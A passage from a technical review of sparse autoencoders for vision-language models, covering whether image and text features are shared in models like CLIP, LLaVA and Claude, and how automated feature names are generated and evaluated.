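| Right caption found for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can be both interpretable and accurate. The average over the six classification tests supports this, but it depends heavily on the sparse model's four-point gain on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. On ImageNet itself, the sparse model lost 0.9 points. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by a similar amount, 1.3 points, when they replaced the vectors of a smaller CLIP model with an SAE's reconstructions.

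The loss in matching captions to images is larger, and it grows with sparsity. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse vectors concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test usually mention several things. If so, the vectors lose the kind of detail that people ask vision-language models about. That loss didn't show clearly when they built a vision-language model from the sparser encoder and Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The model scored 70.6 on questions about diagrams and 48.5 on reading text in images, compared with 67.2 and 48.9 for the same model built on ordinary CLIP.

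The wide projection also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and 72 times was the largest expansion that Qin and colleagues could fit in GPU memory. They leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters. Their trial runs suggest that extra parameters alone are not enough, because widening the projection without the ReLU brought no improvement.

Unlike the SAE features that Papadimitriou and colleagues examined, most entries of the sparse vectors respond to both pictures and words. A "British" entry, for example, is active on pictures of British money, buildings and food and on the names of British cities. Most entries were already shared between images and text after 1% of training, although what they represented could still change a great deal. One entry represented goatees, then Ryan Gosling, and finally David Beckham. An encoder can therefore learn sparse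 features that images and text share, so the split in ordinary CLIP looks like a result of its training rather than an inherent difference between pictures and words. But LLaVA and many similar models use ordinary CLIP, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings from sparse models don't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP.

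## Do images and words activate the same features inside the language model?

In CLIP's joint space, most features respond either to pictures or to captions, but not to both. We have more reason to expect shared features inside the language model, because the same layers process visual tokens and words, and the model has to describe the image in words. If a photograph of a mug and the word "mug" activated the same feature, we could name the feature from text, where its meaning is easier to check, and use that name for images.

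### A text dictionary that responds to pictures

The best-known examples come from Claude. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the FVU was at most 0.35. The SAEs were trained only on text, yet some features also fired on images. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to both text and images about brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Anthropic's summary of the work describes features for cities, people and chemical elements that respond to images of a thing and to its name in many languages.

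These dictionaries were never adapted to images, so each example is fairly convincing evidence that Claude uses one direction for both pictures and text. The examples don't show how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues picked these four because they were easy to interpret, and caution that they don't represent the whole dictionary.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by an outside reader, objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples. According to these notes, the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time that the Golden Gate feature is active. The same could be true of images. Even if the few pictures that activate a feature most strongly fit its name, those that activate it weakly may not.

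### One dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT

Open models allow a more systematic count. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained five multimodal SAEs with an L1 penalty on a version of LLaVA-NeXT that uses Vicuna 7B as its language model, one each at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The training data came from ShareGPT4V, a collection of 1.2 million captioned images, and every batch mixed visual and text tokens. Each SAE learned about 32,000 features from 1.5 billion tokens. The SAEs are extremely sparse, with an average of 5 features active per token (L0).

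To find out what the features respond to, expert raters looked at examples from the whole range of each feature's activations, with images and text kept separate. Each rater described the image examples and the text examples independently, or declared them uninterpretable, and then judged whether the two descriptions matched. If they did, the feature counted as multimodal. The raters also did this for the language model's own neurons.

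The share of multimodal features rose with depth. The share of multimodal neurons rose too, which suggests that the trend comes from the model and not from the SAEs. The exact shares are uncertain because Rajaram and colleagues sampled only 25 features and 50 neurons, apparently from each layer. With 25 features, a share near one half has a standard error of ten percentage points.

Raters could interpret most neurons and most SAE features, and SAE features only slightly more often. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that neurons are a highly interpretable basis for image information, which fits Cammarata's argument that single neurons are mostly understandable. The SAEs had two clearer advantages. A far smaller share of their features than of neurons responded only to text, and their features were better for reconstructing the directions that separate one ImageNet class from another. Fewer than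 100 SAE features could approximate such a direction well.

Visual tokens may become more like words only after the model has stopped using them. Rajaram and colleagues set all visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time and had a language model grade how coherent the resulting description was. Zeroing them in the early layers ruined the description, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference. They infer that the image information has moved into the text positions by then. This evidence is indirect, since the grade measures whether the description is coherent, not whether it matches the image. But adding a direction to the visual tokens also changed the output less in deeper layers, which is consistent with their inference.

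Rajaram and colleagues also tested whether directions derived from words can change how the model describes images. For a pair of ImageNet classes, they took the difference between the two class names' vectors, either from the model's output matrix or from its hidden layers, and added it to the visual tokens. Neither version changed the descriptions as intended any more than a random direction did, whereas directions computed from images of the two classes worked well. They explain that textual features appear on visual tokens mainly in late layers, which the model doesn't use for captioning.

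This also makes one of their quality checks a weak test in the layers after 12, where the model may barely need the visual tokens. In that check, replacing the visual tokens with the SAE's reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly on three sets of questions about images. When they replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy fell almost to chance. They attribute this drop to the training data, which consisted mostly of captions and contained few multiple-choice questions.

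### Scoring features for shared content

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-V*, measured how strongly a feature connects images and text. They studied the Mistral 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT, and Chameleon and Anole, two related models that have no adapter and convert images into tokens from an image vocabulary. They trained multimodal dictionaries on Obelics, a collection of web pages with images, and text dictionaries on the Pile, a large text collection.

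On Chameleon and Anole, the text dictionaries' reconstructions were worse than setting every activation to zero. On Chameleon, almost 25,000 features were active at once. The multimodal dictionaries did better on all three models, and the one from LLaVA-NeXT also worked on Mistral, the language model LLaVA-NeXT was built on. Even on text, its reconstruction loss was lower than the text dictionaries'. Overall, Lou and colleagues report that the multimodal dictionaries' loss was 38.3% of the text dictionaries' on vision-language models and 50.6% on text-only models.

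It would be surprising if training on images helped an SAE reconstruct text, and part of the difference may be due to sparsity. On LLaVA-NeXT, the multimodal dictionary used 192.5 active features on average and the text dictionary 94.5, and more active features usually mean a lower error. The comparison between text dictionaries trained on Mistral and on LLaVA-NeXT is easier to interpret. Each reconstructed both models' activations about equally well, so learning to process images seems to have left most of Mistral's directions for text in place.

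For the score, Lou and colleagues take the five text tokens and the five visual tokens that activate feature k most strongly. With $t_i$ and $v_i$ for the hidden vectors of these tokens, ordered by activation, the cross-modal weight is

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{t_i \cdot v_i}{\|t_i\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity compares whole hidden vectors, not just what the feature contributes to them. Two vectors can have a high cosine similarity because they share a large component that every token has, regardless of meaning. A low cosine similarity doesn't rule out a shared concept, because the rest of the vectors may differ. Lee and colleagues also found that in CLIP, even a single concept can have different directions for images and text.

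Lou and colleagues then used the weights to choose training data. They took 40,000 preference examples, each with an image and a question, and scored each one by summing the weights of its active features. They fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT on the highest-scoring examples. With the top fifth of the data, the model scored 104.20 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about images. They report this as 108% of the result with all the data.

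A simpler rule, which counts the features active on at least one text token and at least one visual token, did better. With the best half of the data, it reached 108.17, or 115% of the full result. Even ranking examples by their total number of active features generally beat random selection. Because the cross-modal score is a sum, it also favors examples with many active features, so part of its success may be unrelated to shared meaning. Another test kept only the highest-ranked quarter of each image's patches and measured classification accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy stayed close to 70% whether patches were ranked by cross-modal weight or by number of active features.

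The filter did work in other settings. On Chameleon, training on 70% of the same data gave 120% of the full-data result, and training on 10% of a different dataset gave 125%. An existing filter that requires training an extra model did about as well on LLaVA-NeXT, with a slightly higher peak. Lou and colleagues say they don't yet have a theory connecting their measures of similarity to the model's performance. These results are therefore better evidence that SAE activations help select data than that individual features mean the same thing in both modalities.

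### Firing on both without meaning the same

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) directly compared what each feature means in images with what it means in text. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 active features on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. For each feature, one model described the parts of images that activated it. A second model summarized these descriptions, separately summarized the text that activated the feature, and judged whether the two summaries agreed.

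With a plain SAE, 66 to 77% of the features that received any summary counted as multimodal. Among these, the image and text summaries agreed for only 29 to 33%, even though any score above zero counted as agreement. One feature, from a modified SAE in the same work, responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in pictures and to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs in text. Other features match well, such as one that responds to pictures of dogs with their tongues out and to text that mentions this.

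The labels probably account for some of the disagreement. For one feature, the image summary is "a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire" and the text summary is "Big Ben". A strict judge could call these different, even though they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. But the mismatch between pugs and umpires is hard to explain as a difference in detail.

Liao and colleagues' results also don't show the trend that Rajaram and colleagues found. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of multimodal features fell from 77% at layer 5 to 66% at layer 20, and the rate of agreement hardly changed with depth. The two studies differ in the model, the judges and the sparsity, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. Sparsity is a plausible cause, because a dictionary with 256 active features per token has many more weak activations than one with 5.

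Many weak activations also produce overlap by chance. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of all tokens regardless of their content. If each image has 576 visual tokens and each caption has 50, the feature will fire at least once in 99.7% of images and 39% of captions. About 39% of image-caption pairs would therefore seem to share it by chance. The rule that worked best for Lou and colleagues counts overlap in this way, although its activation threshold removes the weakest cases. Comparing each feature with unrelated features that fire equally often would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

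A setting shared by images and text can also mislead people who interpret features. By the middle layers, each vector contains information from the tokens before it, so a feature for beach scenes could fire on a patch of sky and on the word "holiday". People who look only at the highlighted patches and words might see no connection. If they look at the whole photographs and captions, they might find one but name the feature "sea" or "sand", because those are in the pictures too.

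Another problem is that activations on words after the image can contain information from the image. A feature might then fire on "the" in a caption because of something in the picture, and this would look like a response to text. Rajaram and colleagues found that image information reaches the text positions by about layer 12, so this is a real possibility for most of their dictionaries. Recording the text activations without any image in the input avoids the problem. The text dictionaries for Claude don't have it because they were trained on text alone.

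Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, applied this remedy to only one side of their comparison. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 while the model captioned ImageNet pictures. For the text side, they asked the model a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image. For the image side, they showed it a clock, asked for a description without naming the object, and recorded the features active in its response. The top 1% of activated features on the two sides had a large overlap for nearly every class they examined.

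But the response is text, so if LLaVA writes "a clock on a wall", the features for the word "clock" will be active whether or not the visual tokens activated them. The experiment shows that the model uses similar features when it writes about clocks with and without a picture, which we would expect from any model that recognizes clocks. Comparing images with words would require recording the features on the visual tokens themselves. Olson and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory and qualitative.

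A second experiment did cover visual tokens, with one SAE on the adapter's output and another on layer 6. In the examples shown, the patches that activated a feature at the adapter mostly stayed active at layer 6, and more patches became active too. Visual information therefore seems to stay at the same patch positions through the first layers, but this doesn't show whether the features in layer 6 also respond to words.

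### Changing what the SAE learns

Liao and colleagues think part of the mismatch begins on the visual side. A plain SAE reconstructs each visual token separately and ignores which tokens belong to the same object. In one of their examples, a feature for a park bench also fires on the grass. If a feature responds to several things in pictures, its text examples will be harder to match with any one of them.

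Their structured SAE first divides each image into regions. Two patches are likely to end up in the same region if they attend strongly to each other, averaged over all layers of the model, and lie close together in the image. For feature j and region g, let

$$s_j^g = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} z_{ij}^2}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the feature is active on patch i and 0 otherwise. With N features and G regions, the new loss is

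$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{G}\sum_g \sum_j s_j^g$$

The λ₁ term discourages a feature from spreading over several regions. A feature active on four patches adds 4 to the penalty if the patches are all in one region, where its sum is 2, but 16 if they are in four different regions, where its sum is 4. The λ₂ term favors using the same features for patches in the same region, and is calculated in the same way as Kaushik and colleagues' penalty for a picture and its caption.

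The features followed the regions more closely. At layer 15, the average overlap between the patches that activate a feature and the best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect fit. The number of active features fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, and the FVU stayed below 0.01. However, Liao and colleagues measured overlap against regions produced by the same procedure they used in training, so some improvement was almost certain. Patches in the same region also shared fewer features than in a plain SAE, with a consistency score of 0.153 instead of 0.199. Restricting features to one region evidently reduced this sharing more than the other penalty increased it.

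Image and text summaries also agreed more often with the structured SAE, but it had fewer multimodal features. Multiplying the agreement rate by the share of summarized features that are multimodal gives the share of all summarized features that respond to both modalities and have agreeing summaries.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE: multimodal | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
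| Plain SAE: agreement among these | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Plain SAE: multimodal and agreeing | 22.7% | 25.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| Structured SAE: multimodal | 72.1% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 54.9% |
| Structured SAE: agreement among these | 33.7% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Structured SAE: multimodal and agreeing | 24.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% | 17.5% |

At three of the four layers, the structured SAE has a smaller share of features whose summaries agree than the plain one does. It seems to work mainly by turning doubtful multimodal features into image-only features. That helps someone who wants to trust the remaining multimodal features, but it doesn't uncover more shared concepts.

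*SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, trains features to be shared. A single SAE encoder processes both images and captions, and extra loss terms encourage an image and its caption to activate the same features. Each modality has its own decoder, so a feature can have a different direction in each, which fits what Lee and colleagues found in CLIP. Because this training produces the overlap, the overlap doesn't show whether the original models shared anything.

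Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, changed the objective for a different purpose, which was to arrange visual features in a hierarchy. They train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. If $w_j$ is the direction of feature j, $g(w_j)$ its activations in the second SAE and $\hat{w}_j$ its reconstruction, then the combined loss for n features is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\|w_j - \hat{w}_j\|_2^2 + \lambda\|g(w_j)\|_1\Big)$$

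Each feature of the first SAE belongs to the feature of the second SAE that it activates most strongly. For example, the features for trucks and jeeps both belong to "vehicle". The two SAEs train at the same time, so the second also influences which directions the first learns.

Zhao and colleagues score a group of features by how similar the features' images are. They represent each feature by an average of image vectors from a separate encoder, weighted by the feature's activation, and take the mean cosine similarity between the group's members. For LLaVA-1.5-13B on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, SAE++ scored 0.941, compared with 0.811 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.396 for a TopK SAE. The TopK SAE doesn't produce groups, so Zhao and colleagues built them afterward from features that fire together. On two other models, they also grouped every SAE's features with the same clustering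 method. SAE++ still scored highest, with 0.933 on COCO for Qwen3-VL against 0.706 for the next best.

The score doesn't penalize duplicates, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so four nearly identical truck features would form an almost perfect group. Features that fire weakly on most images would also score well together, because their averages would all be close to the dataset average. A steering test gives some independent support. When Zhao and colleagues amplified all the features of a group in Qwen3-VL, the intended concept appeared in 71.0% of the descriptions, compared with 59.9% when they amplified only the group's strongest feature.

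SAE++ could in principle bring together an image feature and a text feature for the same concept if their directions are similar enough. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on images and left language to future work. Two of their three dictionaries come from image encoders. The third, for LLaVA, comes from layer 39 of a 40-layer language model, where the visual tokens can have almost no further effect on the answer.

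## How are features given names automatically?

A dictionary can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers automate the work. They look up the word whose vector is closest to a feature's direction, have a multimodal model name the feature from the images that activate it most, or reuse a name the feature already has from text. Each method limits what a name can express.

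### The nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained SAEs on CLIP's final image vector. They passed the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder T and gave feature k, with decoder direction $d_k$, the name

$$\mathrm{name}_k = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(d_k,\, T(v)\big)$$

If feature k alone were active, the SAE's reconstruction would point along $d_k$. The feature's name is therefore the word CLIP would rank first as a caption for an image containing only that feature's concept. The method takes very little compute because it needs no example images or second model.

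The method also gives every feature a name, however poor the match. Zaigrajew and colleagues' stricter test left most features unnamed. Rao and colleagues kept all the names and asked people to judge a sample of features with high, middling and low cosines. Participants saw the images that most activated each feature and rated whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. Both ratings were lower for features with lower cosines, so a low cosine is a usable warning sign. Some features had consistent images but a wrong name.

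The word list explains part of this. Two features were named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Someone who saw only the name "lisbon" could not tell that the list had lacked a better word.

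Even rough names can be useful. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on named features to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. On test photographs without this pattern, the classifier was right 82.8% of the time. Keeping only the features related to birds raised this to 89.4%, and removing those features instead lowered it to 60.8%.

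The method needs words and features in the same space, which is the main obstacle to using it on a vision-language model. LLaVA-1.5's adapter receives only patch tokens, which were not compared with text during CLIP's training. DINOv2 has no text encoder.

### The strongest images

A multimodal model can describe images in any words and doesn't need a shared space. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, present their pipeline, first released in 2024, as the first of this kind for multimodal models. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which is built on Llama 3. The SAE has 131,072 features, 256 of which are active on each token.

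Zhang and colleagues ran 46,684 images through the model and recorded each feature's activation on the 576 visual tokens that cover the whole picture. For each feature, they averaged the activation over these tokens and picked the five images with the highest average. In these images, they blacked out everything except the most active patches. They then gave the masked images to LLaVA-OneVision-72B, a larger model from the same family, and asked it what the visible regions have in common. They instructed it to answer "Unable to produce descriptions" if it found no meaningful pattern or if only a few scattered spots were visible.

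For one feature, the large model answered that the regions show railway tracks, with varying light and perspective. A small language model shortened this to "railway tracks". Two vision models then found and outlined whatever matched the short name in the images. With A for the area where the feature is active and S for the outlined area, the overlap score is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

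It is 1 when the areas coincide and 0 when they don't touch. The railway tracks scored 0.69.

Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 features in this way. They also showed GPT-4o the highlighted regions for 600 cases and asked whether the name was consistent with them. Two people answered the same question for 60 cases.

| Type of name | Overlap | Overlap on random images | Consistent, by GPT-4o | Consistent, by people |
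|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Part of an object | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Color | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The random baseline of 0.005 is easy to beat, so an overlap of 0.20 is less impressive than the forty-fold difference suggests. The baseline uses five randomly chosen images instead of the five on which the feature is strongest. With 256 of 131,072 features active on each token, the average feature is active on about one of an image's 576 visual tokens, so a random image has hardly any active tokens to overlap with. A harder test would keep the five strongest images and swap in another feature's name. Zhang and colleagues also computed the overlap on the same five images used to generate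 the name, so the score doesn't show whether the name fits other images.

A low overlap doesn't prove that a name is wrong. "Street lamps and signs" scored 0.17 and "written words or phrase" scored 0.10, and Zhang and colleagues consider both accurate. Thin objects can't score well because each activation covers a whole patch. If a lamp post fills a fifth of every patch it crosses, a feature active on exactly those patches scores 0.2.

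The consistency scores are easier to interpret. The score of 0.75 from people is probably the better estimate, although with only 60 cases it could easily be off by ten percentage points. GPT-4o judged names consistent more often than people did for every type of name except objects. A yes also means little if the name is broad, since "an outdoor object" is consistent with a street lamp.

In a smaller test with 100 features per layer, the overlap rose from 0.30 at layer 8 to 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. Layer 32 is the last layer, where visual tokens can no longer affect the answer. Layer 25 is also late, since Rajaram and colleagues found evidence that another LLaVA-NeXT model barely uses its visual tokens after layer 12. So the features that are easiest to name may not be the ones the model relies on.

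### One feature through the pipeline

Errors are easier to see with a feature whose meaning we know in advance. Suppose a feature responds to contact shadows, the dark lines where objects rest on a surface. A model could use such a feature to tell that a mug stands on a table and isn't just in front of it.

The first source of error is the choice of images. Averaging over 576 positions favors images in which the feature is weakly active over a large area. In a close-up of a mug, the feature might have an activation of 20 on three patches, averaging 0.10. In a photograph of a buffet, it might have an activation of 2 on 60 patches, averaging 0.21. The five selected images may all be buffets, even though the mug shows the concept more clearly. The explainer also isn't given any images on which the feature is moderately active, so it can't detect that the feature also responds to parked cars.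 And if the collection contained few images of objects on surfaces, the name would be based on whatever else slightly activated the feature. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection wasn't large or diverse enough, and that they may have counted some working features as inactive.

More recent studies choose images differently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows GPT-5.5 the 25 strongest images per feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) picks the five least similar images from the top 20, which makes the explainer less likely to name something that five near-duplicates happen to share. It names only the 100 features with the highest monosemanticity scores. Both papers still use only images that activate the feature strongly.

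Masking adds a second error. When everything outside the active regions is black, our buffet images become a few dark, curved strips. The dishes and the table are hidden, so the explainer may label the feature "dark curved lines", or give no label because the strips are scattered. If it is given the full images with the active regions highlighted, it will probably answer "plates of food". Ro and colleagues found global features in CLIP, and a mask could hide most of what those features respond to.

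The next step shortens the name by prompting for the key entity in the description, so "dark lines under the dishes" could become "dishes", which names one object instead of a relation between two. Such steps can also make the wording vaguer. Chiaburu and colleagues had one model caption each part of an image and another infer the concept from the captions alone, so the second model couldn't recover anything the captions left out. Most of the frequent words in the resulting names were generic.

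Finally, the vision models outline the dishes. The shadow patches lie along the dishes' lower edges, so the overlap could well be near the average of 0.20. A judge who sees highlighted strips touching dishes may accept the name, and the mistake would then not show up in the scores.

Illustrators use the term "contact shadow", but people probably have no word for what many other directions represent, such as stripes of a certain frequency in the upper half of the picture. Zhang and colleagues found many features for simple colors, shapes and patterns that are strongly active on most images. In one image they searched, a feature related to happiness ranked only 78th by activation, below many of these simple features. A short name such as "curved shape" would be accurate for the simple features, but we would learn little from it about when they fire.

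### Describing an image that isn't there

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, get a name without any example images. They feed a plain white image to a vision-language model and add a feature's decoder direction to the encoder's vector at every patch position i:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, d_k$$

The language model is then asked to describe the picture. If $d_k$ stands for branches, it should describe branches even though the picture is blank. The strength α was chosen on a separate set of 500 features. The experiments used dictionaries of 8,192 features for the encoders of two open vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.

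Ferrando and colleagues compared this with naming a feature from the five images that activate it most strongly, either masking the inactive patches or overlaying a heatmap of the activations on the full image. They also tried a hybrid, adding the direction while the model processed those five images. They measured overlap with outlined regions and also computed a ranking score. This score is the probability that a picture made from the name by an image generator activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so guessing gives 0.5.

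| Source of the name | Overlap, Gemma 3 | Ranking score, Gemma 3 | Ranking score, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five strongest images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Five strongest images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The methods barely differ in overlap, which is another reason not to rely on it alone. The blank image gives the worst names by the ranking score, and the hybrid gives the best. Names from the blank image improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, so this method may catch up as models improve.

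The main advantage of a blank image is that it has no background or foreground to confuse. One feature's strongest images led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image gave a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues call the mistake in the first name contextual bias. They examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in overlap, and counted how often a feature that the blank image identified as background got the name of an animal from its strongest images. With heatmaps this happened for 125 of the 300 features in both models, and with masks for 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. Because they chose features on which the methods disagreed, these counts don't measure how common the bias is in a whole dictionary.

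Masks therefore reduce contextual bias, yet heatmaps get better ranking scores. This may be partly because the score can reward a wrong name. If a feature responds to branches but its name describes a bird, the generator may draw the bird on a branch, and the feature will respond to the branch. The extra context in a heatmap may also help the explainer recognize the image content. The results in the table aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

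The names from the strongest images usually scored better when the blank image led to similar names, so agreement between methods is a useful check. Ferrando and colleagues also picked the best available name for each feature and dropped features with an overlap below 0.2 or a weak response to generated pictures. About 5,000 of the 7,690 active features remained, so roughly a third had no acceptable name from any method.

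Unlike the other methods, naming from a blank image can provide evidence about what the adapter passes on. The direction enters in the middle of the encoder and the language model writes the description, so a correct name is evidence that the feature's effect survives the adapter. A failure is ambiguous, because the feature may mean nothing, the adapter may suppress it, or the language model may be unable to describe it.

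One can also train a model to describe features, as Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) did for text models in *SAEVerbalizer*. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model and train the later layers to output the feature's existing description. With a 27-billion-parameter model and a dictionary at layer 16, the trained model's descriptions of new features drawn from the whole dictionary agreed with the existing ones 52 to 56% of the time. For a dictionary at layer 53, they agreed at most 27% of the time on such features. Language models also wrote the existing descriptions, so a new description that disagrees isn't always wrong.

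### Borrowing a name from text

If a text dictionary's features also fire on visual tokens, their existing names can be used for images. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes this approach because, it argues, the features of a vision-only SAE are difficult and ambiguous to label. The names come from text, so the evidence for them is at least in the same form as the names. However, the dictionary can only express what its features already distinguish in text, which may not include a contact shadow in the lower left of a picture. A name that is right for text can also be wrong for images, as with Liao and colleagues' feature for "umpire" and pugs.

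The borrowed names also contain errors of their own. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features of language models. One feature of Gemma 2 9B has the default description "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about web pages, written to fit that description, didn't activate the feature at all. The paper's own description mentions the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text written to fit it produced an activation of 136. The default description covers the right general area but doesn't predict when the feature activates.

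Across three language models with two layers each, texts written from the default descriptions, which GPT-4o-mini generated, triggered the intended feature 16 to 38% of the time. With descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range was 19 to 56%, so the choice of explainer matters a good deal. The explainer from He et al. reached 27 to 58%, but some advantage on this test is expected because it was trained to prefer descriptions whose texts activate the feature strongly.

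### Names for almost every feature, predictions for few

Most studies score only a selection of features, so it is hard to know what the rest of the dictionary looks like. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) scored nearly all the features in their dictionary. They studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays and has the same basic design as LLaVA. Their Matryoshka SAE covers layer 15 of the language model's 32 layers and has 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active per token.

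For each feature, GPT-4o received 50 examples, half of which activated the feature strongly and half not at all, and wrote a description of what the active ones had in common. A language model then had to predict from this description alone whether the feature was active on up to 200 new examples, again split evenly where possible. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of predicted activations that are real, with recall R, the share of real activations that the model predicts:

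$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4o described 16,299 features, or 99.5% of the dictionary. Only 288 of these (1.8%) scored above 0.75. About 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as the level of guessing.

Even for the 8,500 or so features in between, the scores are less impressive than they seem. A model that always predicts "active" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A description that fits every chest X-ray report can therefore score well above 0.5 without distinguishing anything. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too general. Seventeen features got the same description, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", and the one they cite scored 0.50.

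The highest-scoring descriptions were specific. One about placing or removing chest tubes scored 0.96, and one about the word "however" in clinical findings scored 0.93. But among the 61 features that scored above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues noticed seven apparent repetitions, including two features for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle below the lungs). A description can predict a feature's activations well without distinguishing it from similar features.

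The low share of good descriptions may not carry over to visual tokens in LLaVA, because Bouzid and colleagues mainly studied how a radiology model represents its text. To avoid interpreting incomplete images, they kept only the last of the 1,369 visual tokens for each X-ray. The training data contained about 219 tokens per report, at most three of them visual. GPT-4o also received only text, because earlier work had questioned whether general models can read X-rays reliably. If a feature responded to something visible only in the image, GPT-4o had to infer it from the surrounding words.

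Bouzid and colleagues' figure is still a useful contrast to the 75% of names that people accepted in Zhang and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a name fits the regions that produced it, which a vague name does easily, while Bouzid and colleagues tested whether it predicts activations on new examples, including ones where the feature does not activate.

A poor score can mean that either the name or the feature is at fault. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help researchers tell which it is for text models. To find faulty features, they look for activations with no coherent pattern and for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. To find faulty names, they look for descriptions that miss the form of the words, such as a shared prefix, or the context, such as topic or tone. The seventeen MAIRA-2 features that share one description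 may be fragments of one concept, or GPT-4o may have missed what sets them apart. Fixing the first problem would mean retraining the SAE, while fixing the second would mean rewriting the descriptions.

Kim and colleagues also warn of a closed loop in which language models both write the descriptions and grade them. Their tool collects descriptions from three models and scores from three metrics. They treat agreement as a sign of reliability but leave the judgment to a person, and a classifier then extends that person's labels to the remaining features. They acknowledge that models with similar training can still agree on the same mistake. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids model-written names by matching features of CLIP and DINOv2 to concepts that people have marked in images. This gives an independent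 standard, but only for concepts that people have annotated.

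## How can we tell whether a feature means what its name says?

A feature named "railway tracks" should be active on pictures of railway tracks and inactive on other pictures. If it isn't, the name may be wrong, or the feature may respond to several unrelated things that no short name can cover. If a feature passes this check, we may still learn little about the model from it, because even a dictionary with partly random directions can contain features that are easy to name. Each available test can detect only some of these problems.

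### Do a feature's images look alike?

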